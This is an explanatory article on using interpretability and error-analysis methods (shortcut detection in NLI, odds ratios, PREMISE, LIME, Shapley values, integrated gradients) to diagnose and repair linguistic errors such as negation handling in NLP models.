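# Using interpretability methods to find and fix linguistic errors in NLP models

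## The claim that explaining a model helps to fix it

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems for handling human language. Many of these systems are classifiers, which assign a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. To build a modern classifier, people label a large collection of texts, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match most of the labels, so nobody writes the rules by hand. Developers hold back some labelled texts as test data, and the model's accuracy is the share of these it labels correctly.

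Nobody can read the adjusted numbers directly, so the cause of a mistake is hard to find. Interpretability methods are attempts to find it. Some, called attribution methods, score how much each word of a text contributed to the answer. Others look for recognisable patterns inside the model. Researchers have long hoped that such explanations would also help people repair the model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) defines interpretability work as actionable if its insights guide actions toward some goal outside interpretability, such as better performance. The definition counts only decisions that people would not have made otherwise, so an explanation doesn't count if it leads a developer to collect training data they were going to collect anyway.

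### Three tasks and one dataset

Most of the experiments use three tasks, including sentiment classification and toxicity detection. In sentiment classification, the model labels a text as favourable or unfavourable. In toxicity detection, it labels an online comment as abusive or not. CivilComments, a common dataset for toxicity detection, also records whether a comment mentions any of eight demographic identities, so researchers can check whether a model wrongly labels comments as abusive when they only mention a group.

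In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the hypothesis as following from the premise (entailment), conflicting with it (contradiction) or doing neither (neutral). For example, the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way" contradicts the hypothesis "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later."

That pair comes from MultiNLI (MNLI), which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It holds 433,000 pairs in ten genres of American English, including telephone calls and travel guides. Paid workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. The training data and the "matched" test pairs come from the same five genres. The "mismatched" test pairs come from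 the other five, so they provide a modest test of transfer to new genres. An older dataset, SNLI, uses the same method with image captions as premises.

### A model that answers "contradiction" to "not"

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that negation words strongly indicate the contradiction label, because workers who have to write a false sentence quickly often just negate the true one. They also trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It could not have been doing inference, since it never saw a premise, but it still labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI correctly. Always guessing the most common label gives about 35%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Jaimes, 2025) reports 61.6% accuracy on SNLI for a small neural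 model trained only on hypotheses, compared with 89.4% for one trained on both sentences.

A cue is any property of a text that a model might use to choose a label. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in one dataset but is not valid evidence for that label in the task itself. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives the example used throughout, a model that answers "contradiction" to any input containing "not".

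A model's accuracy score would hardly reveal that it treats negation as a sign of contradiction. Williams and colleagues found that 31% of MNLI's development pairs contain a negation, and that 48% of those are contradictions. A model that answered "contradiction" to every negated pair and got everything else right would score about 84%. Scoring the negated pairs separately does not help much either. The strongest of the three models that Williams and colleagues trained did slightly better on negated pairs (75%) than on the whole set (72%), yet they suspected that their models were using negation to predict contradiction.

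Catching the shortcut requires picking out the negated pairs whose correct label is *not* contradiction, all of which the imagined model gets wrong. This is linguistic error analysis, which sorts mistakes by the language phenomena they involve, into categories narrow enough that the shortcut and the correct rule give different answers. McCoy and colleagues did this for another shortcut, the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its own words. BERT, Google's then state-of-the-art language model, did well on MNLI but had 0% accuracy on pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", where the second does not follow from the first.

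Much newer models also make errors with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight large language models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in about half of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%.

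### Explain, collect feedback, update

The idea of using explanations to repair a model is older than BERT. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, surveyed 15 studies going back to 2009 and found a common workflow. The system shows people an explanation of the model, they give feedback, and the developers use it to update the model, once or over several rounds.

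One example used to support the claim is a 2016 experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues on a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts by topic. The dataset contains many accidental patterns. Some punctuation marks, for instance, are more common in one newsgroup because of the habits of the people who posted there. Crowd workers saw ten predictions with a relevance score for each word and marked the words that should not have influenced the classifier. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the model. It generalised better after each of three rounds.

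People can update a model through its data by deleting words, correcting wrong labels, or adding new examples. Some studies let people adjust the model's parameters directly, which is feasible only when people can interpret those parameters. Other studies changed the training process, for example by switching off internal features that people had judged irrelevant.

The 15 studies mostly debugged simple models. Five used Naive Bayes, which in effect adds up a weight for each word, and five more used logistic regression or support vector machines, which also work from word counts. Only two used BERT or its close relative RoBERTa. Thirteen dealt with classifying single texts, one dealt with inference, and all of them used English. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni acknowledged that many of the bugs were so obvious that simple preprocessing, such as stripping punctuation, could have removed them,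 and that the workflow had seen little use outside research. They also doubted that marking single words would help much in inference, where errors often involve how two sentences relate. The survey is good evidence that the workflow can succeed on models that count words, but weak evidence about later models.

### The argument in five steps

Behind the workflow is an argument with five links. For the "not" example it runs as follows.

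1. The model's errors share a cue: many of them fall on pairs that contain "not".
2. An explanation reveals the cue.
3. A person judges the cue irrelevant to the task.
4. A repair, meaning a change to the model's data, training or internals, removes the model's dependence on it.
5. The model improves.

Every link has failed somewhere while its neighbours held.

A single cue may account for few of a model's errors. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) reports that 58.4% of the SNLI pairs with a negation are contradictions, against 33.3% by chance, and that a classifier had learned this pattern. But only 3.3% of contradictions contain a negation, so even completely correcting the classifier's reliance on negation would leave nearly all of that dataset unaffected. Gururangan and colleagues likewise found that even the words most strongly associated with a label were not very frequent,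 so the errors they cause are spread across many minor cues.

An explanation may also point to a cue that the model does not use. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that in MNLI, the odds of a contradiction were ten times higher for pairs with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis than for other pairs. Yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa depended on this pattern. BERT did exploit three other contradiction cues that did not affect RoBERTa, although both models had learned from the same data. Statistics about a dataset therefore cannot establish what a given model has learned from it.

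The human judgement is harder than it looks, and "not" is a good illustration. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compare it with a director's name in a film review. Replace "Spielberg" with another name and the review is as favourable as before, so the name is irrelevant. Take "not" out of "The differential will not grow" and nobody can say any longer whether the sentence contradicts its premise. They describe the difference with two probabilities:

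- The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label changes when the cue changes.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cue to a text without it produces the label.

The director's name is low on both necessity and sufficiency. "Not" is high on necessity but low on sufficiency, because a competent reader must take it into account but shouldn't rely on it alone. A reviewer who marks "not" as irrelevant is therefore wrong, but marking it as relevant leaves the shortcut in place. With sentiment words, the worry is the opposite, that a reviewer could mistake legitimate evidence for a shortcut. "Brilliant" predicts a favourable review just as a shortcut would, but it is the evidence the model is supposed to use.

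Even if the judgement is sound, the repair may replace the old shortcut with a new one. Gururangan and colleagues considered deleting every contradiction that contains "no". The word would then appear mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, and a model could learn to treat "no" as evidence against contradiction.

Finally, a repair can remove the cue and make the model worse. Joshi and colleagues erased information about word overlap from RoBERTa's internal representations, and accuracy fell sharply on the group of pairs that such a repair is supposed to help. Erasing an artificial cue that was irrelevant, a pair of exclamation marks, did little harm. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the cues they had confirmed in BERT, accuracy on matched MNLI pairs dropped by about 15 percentage points. They also ran the same repair twice on toxicity detection, once using their own cues, mostly mentions of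 identity groups, and once using a list of insults. Compared with the insult list, their own cues produced a model that was more accurate on harmless comments about all eight groups but less accurate on abusive comments about them, so whether the model improved depends on which mistake does more damage.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The second link, from explanation to cue, depends on the difference between plausibility and faithfulness, which the early work often blurred. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what the model did. A display that highlights "not" in a wrongly labelled pair is plausible to anyone who knows how workers wrote the hypotheses, but it is faithful only if "not" caused the model's answer.

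People cannot tell by looking at an explanation whether it describes the model accurately. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether people work better with explanations does not settle the question either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misdescribed the model.

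Confusing plausible explanations with faithful ones is especially harmful when developers are trying to find and fix a model's errors. A faithful explanation of a model that relies on a bad shortcut should look odd. Developers who choose an explanation method because its output seems sensible will tend to choose one that hides such shortcuts.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any method would ever be strictly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so loses something. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and kind of input. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure degrees of faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the existing tests rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary from one task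 or model to the next.

### Two claims that can come apart

People who say that explanations are useful for debugging may mean either of two things. The repair claim is that explanations help people remove errors. The validity claim is that explanations show whether a model is linguistically valid, meaning that its decisions depend on the language phenomena the task is supposed to measure.

If a faithful explanation establishes that the word "not" alone produces the "not" model's answer, then the answer to the validity question is no. The developer still does not know whether to change the data, the training or the model's internals, and every option may fail in one of the ways described above. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for firmer foundations in explainability research, argues more generally that an intervention based on an explanation is ill-posed until someone specifies what it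 may modify. In the paper's survey of practitioners, 38.2% could not fit explanations into their workflows.

Now suppose the explanation is wrong. It highlights "not", but the model actually relies on the whole wording of the hypothesis and doesn't use the premise. Misled by the explanation, the developer adds several thousand pairs in which a negated hypothesis does follow from its premise. The model can fit these only by using the premise, so its accuracy on negation rises even though the explanation was wrong.

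Something a little like this may be happening in current research on negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", for which the model preferred the right continuation only 50.5% of the time. The paper traced the failures to attention modules, which carry information between words, in the model's later layers. Switching these off raised the figure to 67.8%. That is the best result from trying the cut at different layers, so it probably somewhat overstates the method's benefit. According to the paper, the model handles negation mainly by building a representation of the negated idea ("solid" or "liquid" for "not gas"), and only secondarily by suppressing "gas".

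Yoon and colleagues studied several models, including a version of the same Llama, and described the process differently. In their account, a model suppresses the original answer and promotes a favoured alternative of the same type, and it fails when the suppression is too weak. They used this diagnosis to design a training objective that requires a larger shift the more confident the model was in its original answer. This also reduced the failures.

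The two groups used different prompts, and each account may be right for its own prompts. But both groups produced a repair, so a successful repair doesn't show which account is right. It doesn't establish linguistic validity either. After the switch-off, Llama still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, and the prompts covered only explicit markers such as "not", leaving out "seldom", "nobody" and "unhappy".

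## Finding linguistic patterns in a model's errors

A developer can first check whether a model's errors share a cue by counting errors, before explaining any prediction. The developer runs the model on labelled texts that were not in its training data, records which answers were right, and then tags every text for linguistic phenomena. A word list finds most negation, and a grammatical parser can find relative clauses, but someone usually has to read the text to find idioms or dialect.

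Annotators must also tag the texts the model got right. If 24 of 100 errors contain a negation, that means little without knowing how common negation is in those texts. Annotators should not know which answers were wrong, since people look harder for a phenomenon where they expect errors.

### Error rates and odds ratios

Suppose a model mislabels 100 of 1,000 test items. Sixty of the 1,000 items contain a negation, and the model mislabels 24 of them. The other 76 errors are among the 940 items without one. The error rate is therefore 24/60 = 40% with negation and 76/940 = 8.1% without it, a difference of about 32 percentage points.

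Researchers often report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an error are the number of errors divided by the number of correct answers, which gives 24/36 = 0.667 for the negated items and 76/864 = 0.088 for the others, so the odds ratio is about 7.6. The error *rate* is only about five times as high, so an odds ratio of 7.6 does not mean that errors are 7.6 times as frequent. A developer can still estimate the odds ratio after tagging all the errors but only a random sample of the correct answers, which saves a lot of reading.

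The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.3 to 13.4 for this odds ratio. Small samples give much wider intervals. *Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters* tested whether language models misclassify longer hospital letters more often. For the model Qwen3, with 650 letters, each extra 100 words lowered the odds of a correct answer by 14%, with an interval of 7% to 21%. For GPT 5.1, with 50 letters, the interval ran from a 22% decrease to a 17% increase, which is too wide to show whether length mattered.

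A large odds ratio does not guarantee that fixing the errors will improve overall accuracy much. If the model did as well on negated items as on the rest, it would make about five errors on them instead of 24, and its overall accuracy would rise from 90% to about 92%. The 40% error rate may also be an average over two groups with very different error rates. The "not" model would produce exactly these figures if 36 of the 60 negated items were contradictions, so the developer should also split the negated items by their correct label.

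### Testing hundreds of patterns

Chance alone would put about six errors among 60 items, so 24 is convincing without much statistical analysis. Weaker patterns are harder to judge, and a developer looking for them may test hundreds of words and constructions. By convention, a pattern is significant if chance would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. Among 200 patterns unrelated to the errors, about ten will meet this threshold.

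The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a common correction for testing many patterns at once. Each pattern has a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and chooses what share of the findings can be false, say 10%. With 200 patterns, the limit is 0.0005 for the smallest p-value, 0.001 for the second smallest, and so on in equal steps up to 0.10. The developer finds the last p-value that falls below its limit, then keeps that pattern and all the patterns before it.

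Even a real error pattern tends to look stronger than it is, because a search is more likely to pick out patterns that chance has exaggerated. To correct for this, researchers can search one part of the test data and measure the patterns they find again on a held-out part. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, built this check into a procedure called JANUS. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 160 questions that required looking up codes in linked tables. The model got 65% of the questions wrong when finding the code took three lookups, and 7.5% when it took one. The gap was 67 percentage points in the half of the data used for the search and 48 in the held-out half.

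JANUS shuffles the tags to estimate how large a difference in error rates could arise by chance. If 40 of 80 questions carry the tag "long chain", it reassigns those 40 tags at random and recalculates the difference. It repeats this many times and keeps the original pattern only if few of the shuffles produce a difference at least as large. Shuffling had no advantage over the standard Benjamini–Hochberg method, which selected the same six patterns, five of them versions of "long chain". Benjamini–Hochberg also raised fewer false alarms in simulations without any real patterns.

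JANUS confirmed no error patterns on two public benchmarks. This is weak evidence that the errors had no pattern, because the samples contained only 150 and 115 questions. In simulations with samples of the same size and a true difference of 15 points, JANUS detected the difference less than 10% of the time. A larger test set would probably help a developer more than a more sophisticated test.

### Letting a program propose the patterns

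*Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (2021) introduced PREMISE, a method that searches for linguistic patterns in a model's errors without requiring someone to list the phenomena to test first. It takes a set of texts, each marked as correctly or wrongly classified, and returns a short list of word patterns that separate the two groups. A pattern can combine words, such as "how" with "many", and it can include alternatives, such as "what" with any one of "color", "colors" or "colour".

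PREMISE chooses patterns by minimum description length, the principle that the best account of some data minimizes the combined length of the account and the data encoded with it. The worked example shows this in simplified form. A sender must state which 60 of the 1,000 items contain a negation, and the receiver already knows which 100 answers were wrong. Identifying one set of 60 takes about 323 bits. If the sender first states that 24 of the 60 are among the errors and 36 among the correct answers, far fewer sets remain possible, and identifying the right one takes about 290 bits. Linking negation to the errors therefore saves 33 bits, minus a few for stating the link. A word that is equally common in both groups saves nothing, and neither does a second pattern that largely repeats the first, so the list stays short.

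There are too many possible patterns to try them all, so PREMISE works greedily, building up patterns and keeping the candidates that shorten the description. To look for alternatives, it uses word embeddings, numerical representations in which words of similar meaning lie close together. It also applies Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance would produce a split this uneven, and drops patterns that fail. PREMISE doesn't correct the test for the number of patterns, so a developer should still check the results on held-out data.

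*Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) first compares PREMISE with more than ten other methods on artificial data containing known, planted patterns. Some could not finish a single run in 12 hours. The seven that could did poorly, often reporting thousands of patterns where only a few existed. PREMISE recovered the planted patterns even when the data were noisy and one group was much larger than the other.

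PREMISE also found patterns in the errors of visual question answering systems, which answer written questions about a picture. For an older system, Visual7W, the patterns pointed to trouble with counting ("how many"), colours, positions ("on top of") and reading signs ("what does … say"). A newer system, LXMERT, shared some of these weaknesses but not the one with colours. PREMISE also finds patterns among *correct* answers, and some of those were suspicious. Questions about who took the photo were easy because the answer in the dataset was nearly always "photographer". Answers to questions about the time on a clock often counted as correct because both the system's answer and the expected answer were the placeholder for unknown words.

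Only the last experiment tested whether the patterns help fix a model. It used a classifier for named entity recognition (marking names of people, places and organisations) that had done well in development but badly on new text. Further training on sentences that matched the error patterns improved the classifier significantly more than further training on randomly chosen sentences. However, this comparison can't separate the benefit of using the patterns from that of simply training on harder sentences.

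### Common among errors, but not the cause

A pattern can survive every statistical check and still have nothing to do with why the model fails. In the worked example, suppose that the model struggles with long sentences and that negated sentences tend to be long. The counts could then look like this:

| | With negation | Without negation |
|---|---|---|
| Long sentences | 23 of 46 wrong (50%) | 12 of 24 wrong (50%) |
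| Short sentences | 1 of 14 wrong (7%) | 64 of 916 wrong (7%) |
| All sentences | 24 of 60 wrong (40%) | 76 of 940 wrong (8%) |

The odds ratio in the bottom row is still 7.6, but negation makes no difference among sentences of similar length. A developer who added training examples with negation would be addressing the wrong problem. They could discover this by splitting the data by length, but only if they had thought to measure it. UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's automated search for shortcuts, also found patterns that the model did not use.

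One way around this problem is to add the phenomenon to a text and leave everything else unchanged. This is closely related to the counterfactual edit, which removes a cue without changing the correct label. *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) does this for African American Vernacular English, a dialect with nearly 33 million speakers, using rules that insert 11 of its features into standard English test items. Speakers of the dialect in Atlanta checked ten of the rules, and for each one, a majority of the judges accepted more than 90% of the changes.

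Ziems and colleagues measured how often a feature causes errors by applying its rule to MNLI pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly. Among the pairs whose hypothesis the rule changed, they calculated the share of answers that became wrong. The share was 2.9% for changes to verb endings ("she study"), 4.2% for dropped auxiliaries ("we better than before"), and 6.9% (43 of 625 pairs) for negative concord, in which two negative words express a single negation ("he don't have no camera"). RoBERTa switched to "contradiction" in 29 of those 43 pairs. A model that treats negative words as a sign of contradiction would be expected to make this error, since the extra "no" does not change the meaning.

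The highest rate, 9.1% for negative inversion ("don't nothing last"), comes from a single error in 11 pairs, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 41%. The count also leaves out wrong answers that an edit corrects. The vocabulary rule alone produced about 290 new errors, roughly 3% of all the test pairs, but RoBERTa's accuracy fell only from 83.6% to 82.8% with every rule applied at once, probably because many wrong answers became right. Some of the new errors may therefore occur because the model's answers change under any rewording. Rewording the same sentences within standard English would be a way to measure how many.

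### Working with an analyst

With some tools, a person chooses which patterns to look for. In the *Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020), an analyst can filter a dataset in a web browser, compare scores for any subset, and edit a text to see how the prediction changes. The tool handles about 10,000 texts at once. In one demonstration, Tenney and colleagues searched a set of film reviews for "not" and found 56 examples, all of which a BERT model had classified correctly. A model with a true error rate of 5% on such reviews would still classify all 56 correctly about one time in 18. They therefore edited a review that read "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." Removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive. Keeping "not" but replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive, so both words affected the prediction.

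A second demonstration compared the model's accuracy on male and female pronouns in sentences about occupations that mostly men hold. The model had to decide whom each pronoun referred to. When the right answer was the worker, it resolved 83% of the male pronouns correctly but only 37.5% of the female ones. The tool would not have suggested this comparison, so the analyst had to suspect a gender bias first.

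Yuan, Vig and Rajani (2022) designed *iSEA* to automatically suggest initial hypotheses about a model's errors. The program first narrows the vocabulary to fewer than 500 words that help predict errors. It then lists, as rules, the words and word combinations that occur in at least 5% of the texts and are associated with an above-average error rate. The analyst can read the texts that match each rule, see how strongly each word influenced the predictions, and write new rules.

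Yuan and colleagues constructed a scenario in which a developer trains a model on government documents from MNLI and tests it on travel writing, where accuracy drops from 80% to 72%. The word "island" stands out among the errors, and only 15 training examples contain it. When the developer reads the texts, they find several different problems. For instance, the model may not know that the island of Milos is not in Africa. It also fails to connect "financial center" with banks, although "financial" occurs more than 1,000 times in the training data, and adding texts about islands would not fix that failure.

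Yuan and colleagues also watched three language engineers use the program. All three spent most of their time reading individual texts, and one found rules built on prepositions hard to interpret.

### Predicting errors from marked phrases

Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, tried to predict a model's errors before it answered. They used five datasets of idioms, metaphors and metonymy (such as "glass" for the wine in it). Annotators had marked a phrase in each sentence, and the model had to decide whether that phrase was literal or figurative. Mi and colleagues measured how improbable each word was according to the model and how uncertain the model's prediction of the next word was. A small classifier then used these measurements to predict whether the model would answer incorrectly.

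Measurements centred on the marked phrase generally improved error detection for larger models. For Qwen2.5-7B on the idiom dataset, they raised the F1 score, which combines the share of errors a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are right, from 27 to 43 out of 100. Results for smaller models were mixed, and their high scores can be misleading. On one metonymy dataset, even the crudest method scored 98.9 at detecting the smallest Llama model's errors, but a detector that always predicts an error would get the same score if the model were wrong about 98% of the time.

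The method is useful for warning of possible errors when someone has already marked the difficult phrases, but such marking is rare outside research datasets. It does not show what went wrong, because an unusual phrase may be both improbable and hard for the model without one causing the other.

### Language models that sort errors

Reading errors is slow, and since 2025 several groups have used language models to do it. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a language model identifies the first major mistake in each wrong answer and gives it a short label. It then merges the labels into broader categories. This produced 17 categories, such as "computation error" and "missing required element", from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets.

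The method suits models that write out their reasoning. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left out many classification tasks because a bare label such as "negative" gives too little information to diagnose an error. Their accuracy check was also fairly easy to pass, because a second language model only had to choose between the assigned category and one picked at random. It chose the assigned category 92% of the time.

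*MedError* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test by comparing language models with experts, who had sorted 1,187 errors that language-processing systems made on hospital notes. Negation was among the three most frequent categories. The best of the six language models, GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of only 0.505 when sorting errors into 26 categories and 0.637 with 15. Newer models may well do better. Using a language model's analysis to refine a system produced modest but consistent gains.

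Error counts also vary with the language model used to describe the errors. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for checking each step of a model's reasoning, used Qwen3.5-27B to describe errors and grouped the descriptions into eight categories. A rerun with Gemma-4-31B produced much the same categories in different proportions. A language model's categories are therefore a reasonable list of errors to look for, though its counts are a poor basis for an odds ratio.

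Asking annotators for fewer judgements may be a better compromise. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tests this on groups of errors in toxicity detection, such as errors on comments about one demographic group. An annotator labels whether selected errors belong to a given group of errors, and a program predicts the rest. The method worked best when the annotator labelled the errors with the most uncertain predictions, and it then needed only 2–10% of the available labels to achieve competitive accuracy.

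### Errors in the labels

An error here is only a disagreement between the model and the label, and sometimes the label is wrong. In the PREMISE experiment on names, some error patterns came from Bible passages where nobody had labelled the names. Two of the three engineers who tried iSEA suspected that some of the errors it grouped were labelling mistakes.

In *A data centric HitL framework for conducting a systematic error analysis*, El-Sayed, Nasr and colleagues (2025) examined the errors that four classifiers made when assigning emotions to Arabic tweets. Seven of the researchers, all native Arabic speakers, sorted the errors by hand. The team also used two attribution methods to see which words had influenced the classifiers. The classifiers tended to label tweets mentioning the Olympics "none", meaning no emotion. Replacing the word with a synonym or a more general term corrected the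 label for most of the misclassified tweets. Tweets in dialects other than Egyptian also caused errors. In many cases, though, the classifiers' answers were more accurate than the official labels. For example, annotators had often labelled sarcastic praise of a rival team "none". The researchers suggested remedies but did not test them.

Some disagreements have no right answer. *On the effectiveness of limited-data large language model fine-tuning for Arabic* describes a group of apparent errors on news reports about happy events, such as a player scoring a goal. Such a report could be labelled positive for the event it describes or neutral for its tone.

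Error rates cannot separate labelling mistakes from model failures, because a consistent labelling mistake also produces a consistent pattern of errors. To tell them apart, someone has to relabel a sample without seeing the old labels or the model's answers. The sample should include answers marked correct, since a model trained on careless labels may have learned to repeat the mistakes.

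## Attributing a prediction to words and linguistic features

Once a developer has a group of errors on correctly labelled texts, they can look for what in each text led to the wrong prediction. Attribution methods give each word a score, which is positive if the word pushed the model towards a label and negative if it pushed the model away from it.

Most methods explain a score rather than the label. A classifier computes a score, often called a logit, for each label and chooses the label with the highest score. A developer can also explain the difference between two scores, such as "contradiction" minus "entailment", to find out why the model chose one label over the other.

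Suppose a sentiment classifier is given the phrase "not bad", and its score for "favourable" is 0 with neither word, −0.1 with "not" alone, −0.8 with "bad" alone and +0.3 with both. A good explanation should show that the classifier got the phrase right by combining the two words.

### LIME: deleting words at random

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, the method that supplied the word scores in the newsgroup experiment. It has four steps:

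1. Make many copies of the text and delete a random selection of words from each.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from which words are present.

The fitted coefficients are the word scores. In symbols, LIME chooses a linear function *g* that minimises

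$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2,$$

where *f*(*z*) is the classifier's score for copy *z* and π(*z*) is the copy's weight. To keep the explanation readable, LIME also limits the number of words with a non-zero score.

The choice of weights can change the explanation considerably. Suppose LIME uses each of the four versions of "not bad" once and halves the weight for each deleted word. The fit then gives +0.7 to "not" and 0 to "bad". With equal weights, it gives +0.5 and −0.2. The classifier is the same in both cases, and nothing about it determines which weights are right. The linear model can also fail to reproduce the score it is meant to explain. With the halved weights, it predicts 0.17 for the full phrase, while the classifier's score is 0.3. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear model may fit badly even close to the original text, and suggested showing users the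 size of the misfit.

### Shapley values: adding words in every order

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a text, the method adds the words one at a time, credits each word with the change in score when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders. "Not bad" has only two:

| Order | Credit to "not" | Credit to "bad" |
|---|---|---|
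| "not", then "bad" | −0.1 − 0 = −0.1 | 0.3 − (−0.1) = +0.4 |
| "bad", then "not" | 0.3 − (−0.8) = +1.1 | −0.8 − 0 = −0.8 |
| Average | +0.5 | −0.2 |

The two averages add up to +0.3, the score of the phrase. For a text with a set *N* of *n* words, the Shapley value of word *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where *v*(*S*) is the model's score when only the words in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*.

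Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on these values. They considered explanations that give each word one number and add the numbers up, a class that includes LIME, and proved that only Shapley values have all of these properties:

- The numbers add up to the model's score.
- Words missing from the text get zero.
- If the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whatever other words are present, the word's number does not fall.

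Lundberg and Lee also found the weights that make LIME's regression produce Shapley values. These weights are largest for copies that are nearly complete or nearly empty. For a ten-word text, a copy with one or nine words gets 70 times the weight of a copy with five. LIME's own weights are smallest for nearly empty copies.

A text of *n* words has 2ⁿ versions if each word can be kept or removed. That is more than a billion for 30 words, so in practice SHAP samples them. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) followed the SHAP software and used 2,048 versions, plus two for each word or other unit scored. Scoring each word of a 200-word review would therefore take 2,448 runs of the model.

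All these calculations depend on how a word's absence is defined. A program can delete the word, replace it with a placeholder, or average the score over many replacement words. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages over replacements that fit the remaining words, but this takes a lot of computation, so they usually treat the words as independent. The model may then have to score nonsensical text unlike anything in its training data.

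### Integrated gradients: fading the text in

A developer with access to the model's weights can use gradients instead of deleting words. A gradient measures how fast the score changes when an input changes slightly. Since a word cannot change slightly, the method works on the numbers in its embedding.

The gradient at the actual text can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although the input accounts for the entire score.

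Integrated gradients, the method they proposed, averages the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline *x*′ to the actual input *x*:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, a program creates between 20 and 300 evenly spaced blends of the baseline and the input and computes the gradient at each one. It then averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. Adding the results for all the numbers in a word's embedding gives the word's score. The word scores should add up to the difference between the model's scores for the text and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check this and to use more blends if the total doesn't match.

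For "not bad", let *a* and *b* run from 0 (word absent) to 1 (word present) for "not" and "bad" respectively, and suppose the score is −0.1*a* − 0.8*b* + 1.2*ab*, which matches all four scores. At the full phrase, the gradients are +1.1 for "not" and +0.4 for "bad", so even "bad" looks favourable. Averaged along the straight line from *a* = *b* = 0 to *a* = *b* = 1, the gradients are +0.5 and −0.2, the same as the Shapley values.

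Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here because the formula is so simple. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the two methods can differ when a model's score is the smaller of two inputs. If the inputs rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3, integrated gradients attributes the whole change to the smaller input, whereas Shapley values split it equally. The researchers considered it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer.

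Choosing a baseline is harder for text than for images, where a black picture is an obvious candidate. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros. No real word has this embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents a completely unimportant word. Zafar and colleagues instead suggest the placeholder for unknown words. *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that a baseline should reflect what the developer wants to compare the text with, and that shuffled inputs, which serve this purpose in DNA research, would often be ungrammatical in language.

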